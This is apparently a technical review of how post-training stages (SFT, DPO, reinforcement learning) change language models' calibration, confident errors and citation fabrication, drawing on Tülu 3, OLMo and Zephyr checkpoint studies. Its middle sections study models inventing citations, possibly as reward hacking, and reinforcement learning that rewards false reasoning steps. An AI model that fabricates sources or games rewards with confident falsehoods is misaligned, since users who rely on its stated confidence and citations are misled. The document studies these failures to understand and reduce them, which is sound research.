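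P(True) can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. The base version of Gemma 3 4B has the lowest P(True) ECE of the six, but its Brier score is 0.188, and a model that gave every option a probability of 25% would score 0.1875. Gemma's P(True) is therefore almost useless for telling right options from wrong ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B has a Brier score of 0.099, so its P(True) does separate them.

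Tuned models in their usual format were worse calibrated than their base versions in all 18 comparisons, which covered six models and three ways of asking. The evidence that tuning harms calibration is therefore stronger than the evidence that base models are well calibrated. However, when the answer was in the user's message and the model chose a phrase, five of the six tuned models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than their base versions.

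An older result seems to conflict with these. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its answer probabilities, even after a temperature correction like the one above. In the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, tuned models' stated percentages were worse calibrated than their letter probabilities, with an average ECE of 0.61 compared with 0.22. Much of the difference may come from which answers the researchers asked about. Suppose a model states 90% for any answer put to it, and 75% of the answers it chooses itself are right. Its ECE is 0.15 when judged on its own choices, as in the older study, and 0.65 when judged on all four options, of which 25% are right.

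## Finding the stage where the change appears

To separate the effects of the stages, researchers need the intermediate checkpoints, which a few developers release. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 have public checkpoints from after SFT, after DPO and after the last round of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 has one such series for its reasoning model, Think, and another for Instruct. Zephyr, an older chat model built on Mistral 7B, has a checkpoint from after SFT and another from after DPO. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chat models respond to dialect, uses ten series in which each public checkpoint differs from the one before it by a single stage.

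### Holding everything else fixed

Researchers ask every checkpoint the same questions, with the same wording and decoding settings, and attribute any difference between two neighbouring checkpoints to the training stage between them. They usually decode greedily, always taking the model's most probable next token, so that random variation between samples doesn't affect the comparison.

The prompt is harder to hold fixed. Base models need a few solved examples to follow the format, while tuned models use a chat template, and the template can raise confidence by itself. The SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of one series can all use the same template, so the effects of DPO and RLVR are easier to measure than the effect of SFT, where the weights, the prompt and the style of answer may all change at once.

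Results should report abstentions separately, because small changes to the prompt can strongly affect how often a model abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested SFT, preference-tuned and final checkpoints from four open series, using a prompt that stated how the answers would be scored. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Without that line, the OLMo 3 checkpoints abstained on 48% to 70% of the questions and the Tülu 3 checkpoints on 5% or 6%. If a training stage makes a model more likely to follow such an instruction, the model will give fewer false answers even if it is no better at recognising what it doesn't know.

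Abstention can also improve at one training stage and worsen at another. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, tested Tülu 3 after each stage. On most kinds of question, the model got better at abstaining through SFT and DPO, then got worse after RLVR. On questions that leave out necessary information, it got much worse after SFT. An error rate per question would not separate these shifts from any change in what the model believes.

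The results should include correct answers as well as errors. A stage that raises a model's confidence in everything will produce more confident errors and more confident correct answers, so both are needed to tell whether high confidence has become less trustworthy.

### Confident errors in Tülu 3

The most detailed series of this kind comes from Huang and colleagues, who put 22,267 factual questions (12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA) to the four checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The first two columns below give their results as percentages of all questions, and the next two are calculated from those.

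| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | All confident answers | Share of confident answers that are wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.49% | 0.28% | 6.77% | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 14.41% | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 24.08% | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 28.45% | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Huang and colleagues stress that confident errors became 13.7 times as common. That figure is the product of two increases. The final model gives about 4.2 times as many confident answers as the base model, and a confident answer is about 3.3 times as likely to be wrong. The second increase matters more to a user who relies on high confidence. One in every 24 of the base model's confident answers was wrong, compared with one in every seven or eight of the final model's.

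Whether SFT or DPO contributed most depends on the measure. SFT multiplied the number of confident errors by 4.1, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4. But DPO added the most confident errors, 363, compared with 231 for RLVR and 195 for SFT. The share of confident answers that are wrong rose by 3.9 percentage points at SFT, 3.5 at DPO and 1.9 at RLVR, while first-token entropy fell by 0.81, 0.67 and 0.21 respectively. RLVR had the smallest effect by every measure except the number of added errors, where it came second. Huang and colleagues call DPO and RLVR "massive accelerators" of confident hallucination, which describes DPO better than RLVR.

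The later stages made the model surer of its answers but left it knowing about as much as before, so a loss of knowledge doesn't explain the rise. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports MMLU accuracy of 64% for the base model in the same series, 63% after SFT, 63% after DPO and 64% at the end. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, was 77% for the base model and 78% after each later stage.

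A three-token answer with every token right at the threshold has a total probability of $0.95^3 = 0.86$, so a calibrated model could be wrong on up to 14% of its confident answers if they were all at that threshold. Many are presumably well above it, in which case an error rate of 13.5% means the final model is overconfident on these answers, but counting answers above the threshold doesn't show by how much.

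It also cannot show whether confidence became a worse guide to which answers are right. Suppose a stage raised every confidence but kept the order of the answers the same. Answers that used to sit just below 0.95 would cross that line, and because they were wrong more often than those already above it, the share of errors among confident answers would rise. Of the net increase in confident answers, about 12% were wrong at SFT, 17% at DPO and 24% at RLVR, which is what one would expect from moving steadily down a list sorted by confidence. These figures would also fit a ranking that got worse. To tell the two apart, one could check the error rate among the 28% of answers in which the base model is most confident. If it is also about 13%, the training changed only the scale, and a temperature correction would undo most of the harm.

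Moon's results also suggest that the change appears at the DPO step, using a measure that answer length cannot affect. On 500 multiple-choice questions, Moon subtracted each checkpoint's accuracy from the average probability it gave to the option it chose. This gap grew by an average of 9.3 percentage points (95% interval 8.4 to 10.1) between SFT and preference tuning across Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B Instruct and the smaller SmolLM3. The comparison starts at SFT, so it doesn't measure how much SFT itself contributed.

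### How far to trust the sizes

The direction of Huang and colleagues' results is more reliable than their size, because their tables give inconsistent counts. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 22,267 questions, they report 63 confident errors in the series above, 38 in their main comparison of base and tuned models, and 23 in their breakdown by dataset (15 for PopQA and 8 for TriviaQA). The final Tülu 3 model's 852 confident errors are about 14, 22 or 37 times as many, depending on the base count.

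The accuracies conflict as well. In the main comparison, the base model answers 55.3% of all questions correctly. In the breakdown, it answers 32.1% correctly on PopQA and 48.6% on TriviaQA, and no average of those two numbers can reach 55.3%. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model is less accurate than the base model in the main comparison (45.6% versus 55.3%) but more accurate on both datasets in the breakdown.

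Different prompts or grading rules could produce such gaps. Huang and colleagues state that they used identical decoding for every checkpoint in the Tülu 3 series, so comparisons within it should be more reliable than comparisons between tables. They also describe answer length as fixed at about 3.2 tokens throughout, but the base model's answers average 2.5 or 2.6. This smaller discrepancy affects the first step, since only the three tuned checkpoints have similar answer lengths.

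### A false dip in Zephyr

Without controlling for length, Huang and colleagues found 186 confident errors in Zephyr's base model, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO on the same questions. At face value, SFT removed 93% of these errors and DPO then increased their number fifty-fold.

The SFT checkpoint, however, answered in sentences. Its answers averaged about 10 tokens when right and 12 or 13 when wrong, compared with about 3 for the base model, and the filler words pulled the geometric mean below the threshold. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the dip disappeared, and the SFT checkpoint had 1,473 confident errors, more than the base model's 1,341.

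Even without a second threshold, the drop in confident correct answers from 12.96% of questions to 0.36% at SFT would have revealed the problem. If SFT had lowered the model's confidence mainly on questions it couldn't answer correctly, most of the confident correct answers would have remained. Nearly all high confidence disappeared, whether the answer was right or wrong, which suggests that the problem lies in the measure.

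Dividing errors by all confident answers removes part of the distortion, since longer answers lower both counts. The share of confident answers that are wrong then rises from 6% in the base model to 14% after SFT and 17% after DPO. This resembles the Tülu 3 pattern, but the SFT figure is based on only about 93 answers that stayed above the confidence threshold, and these may be unusual.

The DPO step has its own length problem. Zephyr's final answers average 29 tokens when right and 41 when wrong, and the extra words in a long answer can raise the average. First-token entropy drops from 3.15 to 1.98 at SFT and to 0.70 at DPO, which suggests real sharpening at both stages, although stock opening words may explain part of the drop. Zephyr supports the view that later training makes confident errors more common, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much SFT and DPO each contribute.

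### Fabricated citations

The results so far concern confidence. Citations are a convenient way to test for false statements, since a cited work either exists or does not. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) preregistered its hypotheses and analysis, then queried four checkpoints each of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concern well-known works, a third concern real but rarely cited works, and a third have no correct citation.

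Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, producing 43,200 answers. Naboulsi looked up the citations in bibliographic and legal databases, then had a language model with web search review those the databases had not confirmed. The model's judgments were checked against one person's labels. An answer with at least one invented citation counted as a fabrication. Answers without citations counted as clean, on the grounds that declining to cite is honest.

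| Stage | Answers with a citation, Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B | Odds of fabrication relative to base, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21.3% | 18.7% | 5.3% | 1 |
| SFT | 61.5% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 10.0 |
| DPO | 79.8% | 84.1% | 76.1% | 17.1 |
| Final | 80.3% | 84.2% | 76.3% | 17.0 |

The odds of fabrication are the number of answers with an invented citation divided by the number without one. They rise tenfold at SFT, somewhat further at DPO, and not at all at the final stage. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the SFT increase is 5.5-fold to 18.4-fold), but the lack of a rise at the final stage is clear. If that stage were the main cause of invented references, the odds should have risen there.

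The other columns complicate the result, because base models rarely cite anything and a model that cites nothing cannot fabricate under this scoring. Averaged over the three models, the odds of citing at all rise about ninefold at SFT and about 22-fold by DPO, then stay level. These figures are not strictly comparable with Naboulsi's fabrication ratios, which come from a regression that adjusts for differences between questions and models, but the two curves have much the same shape. Much of the increase in fabrication may therefore come from tuned models supplying references where base models do not. Naboulsi accepts that the base models' low rate partly reflects a failure to follow the prompt, not greater care. The choice of denominator matters here again, because fabrications per question rise steeply but fabrications per citation may rise much less.

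#### Obscure works and requests for sources

Naboulsi's main hypothesis was that training rewards answers that look well sourced, whether or not the sources exist. Naboulsi included the questions about obscure works to test this. A model is unlikely to remember a rarely cited paper, so it is about as unable to give a correct citation as it is when none exists. If fabrication came only from failing to remember, it should look similar on both kinds of question. Naboulsi predicted that if training had rewarded fabrication, it would grow fastest across the stages on the obscure works, where the incentive to invent something plausible is greatest.

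Contrary to that prediction, the estimated probability of fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known works as on obscure ones, where it went from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage. The odds ratio for the extra rise per stage on obscure works was 1.09, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.21, which includes 1, meaning no difference. The design had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect it was meant to detect. Naboulsi then added three more models, which raised that chance to 83%, and the ratio came out at 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction. The null result weakens the specific prediction but leaves open whether rewards contributed to the general rise.

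The clearest effect in the study came from changing the prompt with the weights fixed. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, tuned models fabricated in 73.7% of answers, up from 34.2% with a neutral prompt. In the three original base models, the same change reduced fabrication from 9.0% to 0.8%. Asking for citations also tends to produce longer answers with more room for references, so Naboulsi included a prompt that asked for a similarly long answer without mentioning sources. Tuned models fabricated about 28 percentage points less often under that prompt than when asked for citations. The analysis as registered, which relied too heavily on database matches, gives a gap of about 13 points, still well above zero.

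A fourth base model, Qwen2.5 72B, behaved like a tuned one, rising from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations. Naboulsi has no explanation for this. Developers sometimes include instruction data late in pretraining, as the Olmo 3 team did, and a "base" model could learn from that data to comply with such a request.

Compliance is the main alternative to the reward explanation. SFT teaches a model to follow instructions, so a model told to provide two references will provide two, whether or not they are real. Both explanations predict a jump at SFT and a strong response to the prompt. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could distinguish between them.

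Behaviours other than stating falsehoods also change a lot at SFT. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave the OLMo 2 7B series lists of paired items and asked for the partner of one item. Out of 400 trials, the base model failed 194, the SFT checkpoint 58, and the next two checkpoints 49 and 48. Models first learn to answer questions in the expected way during SFT, and many kinds of behaviour, good and bad, change together at that stage.

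### What a checkpoint series cannot show

Comparing a series of checkpoints can show that something changed between two of them, but not which part of the training caused the change, because developers change the data and the objective together. In Tülu 3, for example, the SFT and DPO stages use different loss functions, different prompts, and answers from different sources.

In OLMo 3, whether SFT makes a model more or less willing to admit uncertainty depends on the training data. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares its two 7B SFT checkpoints on mathematics and general knowledge questions. Think-SFT acknowledged uncertainty in 33.1% of its responses and Instruct-SFT in 1.0%, although both stages trained the model to imitate example answers. The Instruct stage started from the Think-SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed, so this second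 round of SFT probably removed a behavior learned in the first. Instruct-SFT also writes no long chain of thought and so has fewer places to express doubt, which may account for much of the gap.

Habits from one stage also carry over into the next. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced odd behaviours in Tülu 3 to quirks in its SFT data. DPO and RLVR unpredictably strengthened some of these behaviours and weakened others, but the behaviours generally persisted. A fault that first becomes visible after DPO may therefore come from the SFT data.

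A cleaner test trains several copies of one checkpoint on the same data and varies only the objective. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The copy trained with SFT had an ECE of 0.034 and the best AUROC, 0.88, compared with 0.81 for GRPO and 0.79 for DPO. This seems to contradict Tülu 3, where confident answers became less reliable at SFT, but the two studies differ in both starting point and data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, while Tülu 3 began from a base model. The Qwen copies were trained on the same seven kinds of task they were tested on, and on examples of judging their own answers, while Tülu 3's SFT mixture was for general assistance. SFT on relevant examples can repair a tuned model's calibration, even though SFT on other kinds of examples can harm a base model's.

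Released checkpoints let researchers vary the data instead. Kou and colleagues started from the public SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B and reran DPO with extra preference pairs that rewarded replies in the user's dialect. Control runs added the same number of ordinary pairs. Adding up to 20,000 dialect pairs did not change how often the model matched dialect features absent from those pairs, but adding 60,000, a third of the total, did. The experiment tested style, but researchers could study overconfidence the same way, by running DPO with and without pairs that reward confident guesses. Huang and colleagues changed the DPO objective rather than the data.

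#### One order, and few recipes

The stages in these series come in a fixed order, so each measured effect depends on what came before. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved OLMo 3 Think more when it followed DPO than when it directly followed SFT. Effects on confidence may depend on order too. Tülu 3's first-token entropy had already fallen from 3.63 to 2.15 before RLVR, which left less uncertainty to remove. RLVR's small effect might have been larger had it come first. The RL-Zero versions of OLMo 3, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, allow a partial check. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* lists six of them, with separate versions rewarded for mathematics, code, following instructions and a general mixture, so they also allow training tasks to be compared.

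The evidence is also less varied than the number of checkpoints implies. Moon points out that OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 share nearly the same recipe after pretraining, and that the preference data in all four series tested effectively come from two sources. Naboulsi's twelve checkpoints use the same two recipes. A result that holds across all these checkpoints may still reflect one institute's choice of data.

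#### Reasoning models

The small RLVR step in Tülu 3 is weak evidence about reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought and produce longer outputs. Tülu 3's RLVR stage rewarded correct mathematics and following instructions that a program can check, but it did not train the model to write long chains of thought. Huang and colleagues then measured confidence in answers of about three tokens.

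OLMo 3 Think is a better series for this purpose because all three of its later stages use data made for reasoning. Two studies of its checkpoints are relevant to confidence and false beliefs, though neither tracks calibration across stages. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that a third of Think-SFT's responses already expressed uncertainty, before any preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Those responses tended to be less accurate than the rest, so the expressed uncertainty gave some information about accuracy. The natural next step is to measure whether DPO and RLVR preserved that link.

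In the other study, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) started with the finished 7B Think model, the last in the public series, and gave it further reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions, rewarding only the final answer. They collected false statements from chains of thought that had earned a reward by reaching the right answer. After the training, the model chose these statements in multiple-choice questions 4.2 percentage points more often than before. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.7 points. This comparison makes it likely that the reward caused most of the difference, which could not be established from the released models alone. The study leaves open whether the same thing happened during OLMo 3 Think's own RLVR stage, which used a different mixture of tasks.

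## What supervised fine-tuning does to confidence and factual accuracy

SFT uses the same token-by-token penalty as pretraining, but it can still make a base model's probabilities less well calibrated because the training text is different. The penalty measures only how well the model predicts the text the developer supplies. Pretraining uses a vast sample of ordinary writing, while SFT uses a much smaller set of example answers, often written by people or models that know things the trained model doesn't.

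### What the model learns when it doesn't know

Suppose a base model can answer 60 of 100 questions. For each of the other 40, it can only narrow the answer down to ten equally likely names. The example answers come from someone who knows all 100, so every one gives the right name and none is "I don't know". If the model gives probability $q$ to "I don't know" on an unknown question and splits the rest evenly among the ten names, its penalty is

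$$-\ln\frac{1-q}{10} = \ln 10 - \ln(1-q)$$

The loss is 3.00 at $q = 0.5$ and 2.30 at $q = 0$, so training eliminates the abstentions. On 100 new questions of the same kind, a model that abstained on half of the 40 unknown questions would give about 18 false answers. The trained model guesses on all 40, gets 4 right by luck and gives 36 false answers.

The model is still perfectly calibrated, because it gives each guess a probability of 0.10 and is right one time in ten. The penalty therefore explains why SFT produces more false answers, but it doesn't by itself explain overconfidence.

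Repetition is one possible cause. OLMo 2 7B made a single pass through about 4 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), whereas its developers tried two or three passes over the SFT data. On a second pass, the model can memorise the 40 names it hadn't learned, and its penalty on them falls from 2.30 towards zero. Nothing in the training set penalises the same confidence on new questions. If the model now gives a probability of 0.9 to one of the ten names and is still right one time in ten, its average penalty on new questions is 4.06, which would show up only in a test on questions held out of the training set.

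Long answers add another problem, which Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described before chat models were common. "Behaviour cloning" means training on demonstrations to make them as probable as possible, which is what SFT does. Let $h$ be a fact that the demonstrator knew and the model doesn't. The model's probability for an answer $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

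Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing $h$ and then writing as if the guess were known to be true. A model that guesses a birthplace will then describe a childhood there in the demonstrator's confident tone. Gao concludes that the objective gives no incentive for calibration. That is true of how the model behaves given what it knows, but its token probabilities can stay calibrated, as in the example above.

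### Experiments on unfamiliar questions

Two experiments from 2024, on models that are now old, tested parts of this account. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model learns one "blind guess" for everything unfamiliar. This is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total penalty on the unfamiliar training examples:

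$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the answer supplied for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training penalty. In SFT, the blind guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples.

Researchers fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by counting how many of 12 sampled answers the pretrained model got wrong. The first copy was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as familiarity fell. The third was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but without the link to unfamiliar questions, and its responses did not vary with familiarity. The training examples therefore have to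 pair "I don't know" with questions the model can't answer if it is to learn when to abstain.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured a similar change in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions derived from Wikidata. To test what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of solved examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers each time. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on half known and half unknown facts, either with true answers for both halves or with "I don't know" for the unknown half. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

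| Answers for the unknown half | Training length | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all | Wrong, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Stopped early | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| True answers | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

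With early stopping, the relabelled examples reduced right answers by about 7 per 100 questions and wrong answers by about 35. The loss function was the same in every row, so the difference must come from the supplied answers.

#### Long answers

A biography mixes facts the model can recall with facts it can't, so researchers have to check each claim separately. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stick to What You Know* for a public set of human-written conversations. For each factual claim in an example answer, they asked Qwen3-4B-Base five questions, twice each, and treated the claim as known if the model recalled it consistently. About 79% of the claims counted as known.

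Becker and colleagues then trained three copies of the base model on the same prompts, varying only which factual claims remained in the answers. Each copy's training data included 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. They tested the copies by asking for biographies of 500 people.

| Known share of claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
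| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |

FActScore averages the share of supported claims in each response, and here it counts a refusal as fully supported. Most of the increase from 38.7 to 69.9 comes from that rule. Without the refusals, the averages would be about 37 and 47. Some of the remaining gain may be because the last copy declined to write about the most obscure people.

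All three copies were trained on the same number of refusals, yet only one learned to refuse often. This fits the result of Kang and colleagues. Refusals mark material unknown to the model when the ordinary answers contain only known claims, but not when those answers are also full of unknown claims. This would also explain why raising the known share from 0% to 50% had almost no effect, since half of the claims in those answers were still unknown to the model. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and it didn't control for the number of claims per answer, which averaged 16.5 in the 100% condition and 12.6 in the 0% condition.

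Using more SFT data did not help. Becker and colleagues also trained the same base model on the far larger Tülu 3 SFT set. The resulting model refused one biography in 500, and 34.4% of its claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT on the small set.

#### Invented cutoff dates

Some of the SFT data used for OLMo 2 had been generated by other models and mentioned a date cutoff, the point at which a model's training data ends. OLMo 2's developers noticed that these examples were associated with models inventing their own cutoff dates and opening replies with "As an AI language model". A model trained on such examples learns to include a cutoff date in this kind of answer, but the examples don't tell it its own cutoff, so it makes one up.

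For the 32B model, Ai2 removed the prompts that mentioned a cutoff and applied the same filter to the preferred answers in its preference data. This changed the training examples but not the SFT objective. The only evidence for the fix is a correlation the developers had noticed, and they revised the synthetic mathematics answers at the same time, so the case doesn't show how much the filter helped.

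### Losing facts the model already knew

Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts makes a model worse on facts it already knew. After 50 passes over only unknown facts, PaLM 2-S answered 55.8% of the best-known test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. A copy trained for the same number of passes on facts it had sometimes got right scored 97.5%.

The damage came late, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. With early stopping, typically after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a line to the test accuracy after each pass:

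$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

The two counts are the numbers of training examples of each kind that the model had learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. When half the training facts are known to the model and half are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 4 points, close to the fall from 43.0% to 38.8% in the first table. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were absent from training. Gekhman and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to give answers it had no basis for.

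Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026) reproduced the effect in newer models and disputed the explanation. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

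To test the explanation, they taught the model facts about made-up places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They argued that if SFT did its damage by teaching a habit of guessing, both kinds of name should do equal harm. Accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after a million new facts with realistic names, but by no more than 4 points with codes, regardless of the number of facts. At 10,000 facts, they also tried two intermediate kinds of name. The more a name's internal representation resembled those of real cities, the more the model forgot, with losses of 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points across the four kinds.

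Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference. They treat the model's memory as a store that pairs a vector $k$ for each place with a vector $u$ for each answer. One training step on a new fact with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old place by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, in proportion to how similar the two places look to the model. An earlier result reported in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points the same way. After a model learns new facts, the words that served as answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

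Interference explains the lost facts better than a guessing habit does, because the model had reliably known those facts, and a habit of guessing when ignorant wouldn't make it get them wrong. The test is weaker evidence against the guessing habit than it looks, since a model could learn to guess only about names like those in training, and a random code is nothing like "Milan". Blind guessing remains an explanation for wrong answers to questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues leave those questions out by defining a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right.

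Accuracy on known facts falls less with more typical SFT data. After Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, its accuracy on these facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started.

### Overconfidence after instruction tuning

The experiments described so far counted wrong answers but did not measure confidence. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of calibration during SFT. The researchers trained the 7B version of Meta's first LLaMA model for three passes on either Alpaca or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, with both sets cut to the same size. They then measured ECE on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU.

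SFT generally made calibration worse, and training on Alpaca harmed it more than training on OpenAssistant. In almost every setting, calibration worsened with more passes over the data, as one would expect if memorisation is to blame. On MMLU, one pass over OpenAssistant made the model better calibrated than the base model, but further passes quickly undid the gain. A single before-and-after comparison could therefore have shown calibration improving or worsening, depending on when training stopped.

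Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca did more harm because its answers are more alike. Alpaca's answers do form tighter clusters when the two datasets are plotted by meaning, but the datasets also differ in authorship and style, so synthetic data as such may not be the cause. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, extra passes over the training data raised ECE by only about 0.001 in many cases. LoRA did much less to protect known facts in experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, who were deliberately teaching the model new facts.

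More recent work changes the loss and keeps the examples. In ordinary SFT, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the example's next token rises to 1. Label smoothing sets the target slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models are overconfident on MMLU, and that smoothing during SFT on Tülu 3 data lowers their calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that smoothing lowered calibration error for every combination of model and SFT dataset it tested. But smoothing discourages high confidence in general, so lower calibration error doesn't show that confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

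### When SFT improves calibration

SFT on a fixed task can make a model better calibrated. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions with the correct letters spread evenly over A to D, its probabilities on unfamiliar questions moved towards 25% each, which is the right prediction when the model has no information about the answer. Training favours this prediction because giving each letter 0.25 produces an average loss of $\ln 4 = 1.39$, while giving 0.97 to a random letter and 0.01 to each of the others produces 3.46.

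In a second version, the correct letter for the unfamiliar training questions was B half the time and C the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's probabilities for B and C each moved towards 50%. If all four letters are equally likely to be correct on the test questions, such a model is overconfident. SFT calibrates a model to its training examples, which helps only if the test questions resemble them.

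The well-calibrated SFT copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct fits this pattern, because its training and test tasks were of the same kinds. A general assistant, by contrast, learns from long free-form answers, but researchers test it on exam questions or obscure facts. Most of the tokens it imitates concern style and phrasing, and few test its factual knowledge. The examples also seldom show how to respond when it lacks that knowledge.

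Training on a single task doesn't guarantee good confidence scores either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed models through ten passes of SFT and measured how well low confidence identified bad outputs. This measure, which resembles AUROC, could drop by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next, and it also varied with the number of training examples.

Whether the examples or the objective is at fault depends on the problem. The evidence points to the examples as the cause of false answers to questions the model can't answer, since training on "I don't know" instead removed most of these errors under the same objective. Changing either the examples or the objective can reduce overconfidence and the loss of known facts. Kaplan and colleagues kept the unknown facts in the data but added a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, which had seen only known facts.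 This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. The amount of training also matters. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, stopping early prevented most of the loss of known facts without changing the examples or the objective.

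## What preference tuning does to confidence

Pretraining and SFT both penalise a model for giving low probability to the text it is trained on. Preference tuning replaces that penalty with a score for how much a judge likes an answer, and the score doesn't depend on whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Training can then make the model overconfident by concentrating probability on whichever answer scores slightly higher, even when the scores reflect people's preferences perfectly. The scores can also favour answers that sound sure.

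### How a slight preference becomes near-certainty

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model $r$ to judgements on pairs of answers. They usually assume that the chance of a judge preferring answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in reward (the Bradley–Terry model):

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Under this assumption, a difference of 0.2 means that judges prefer the first answer 55% of the time. The developers then train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

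$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

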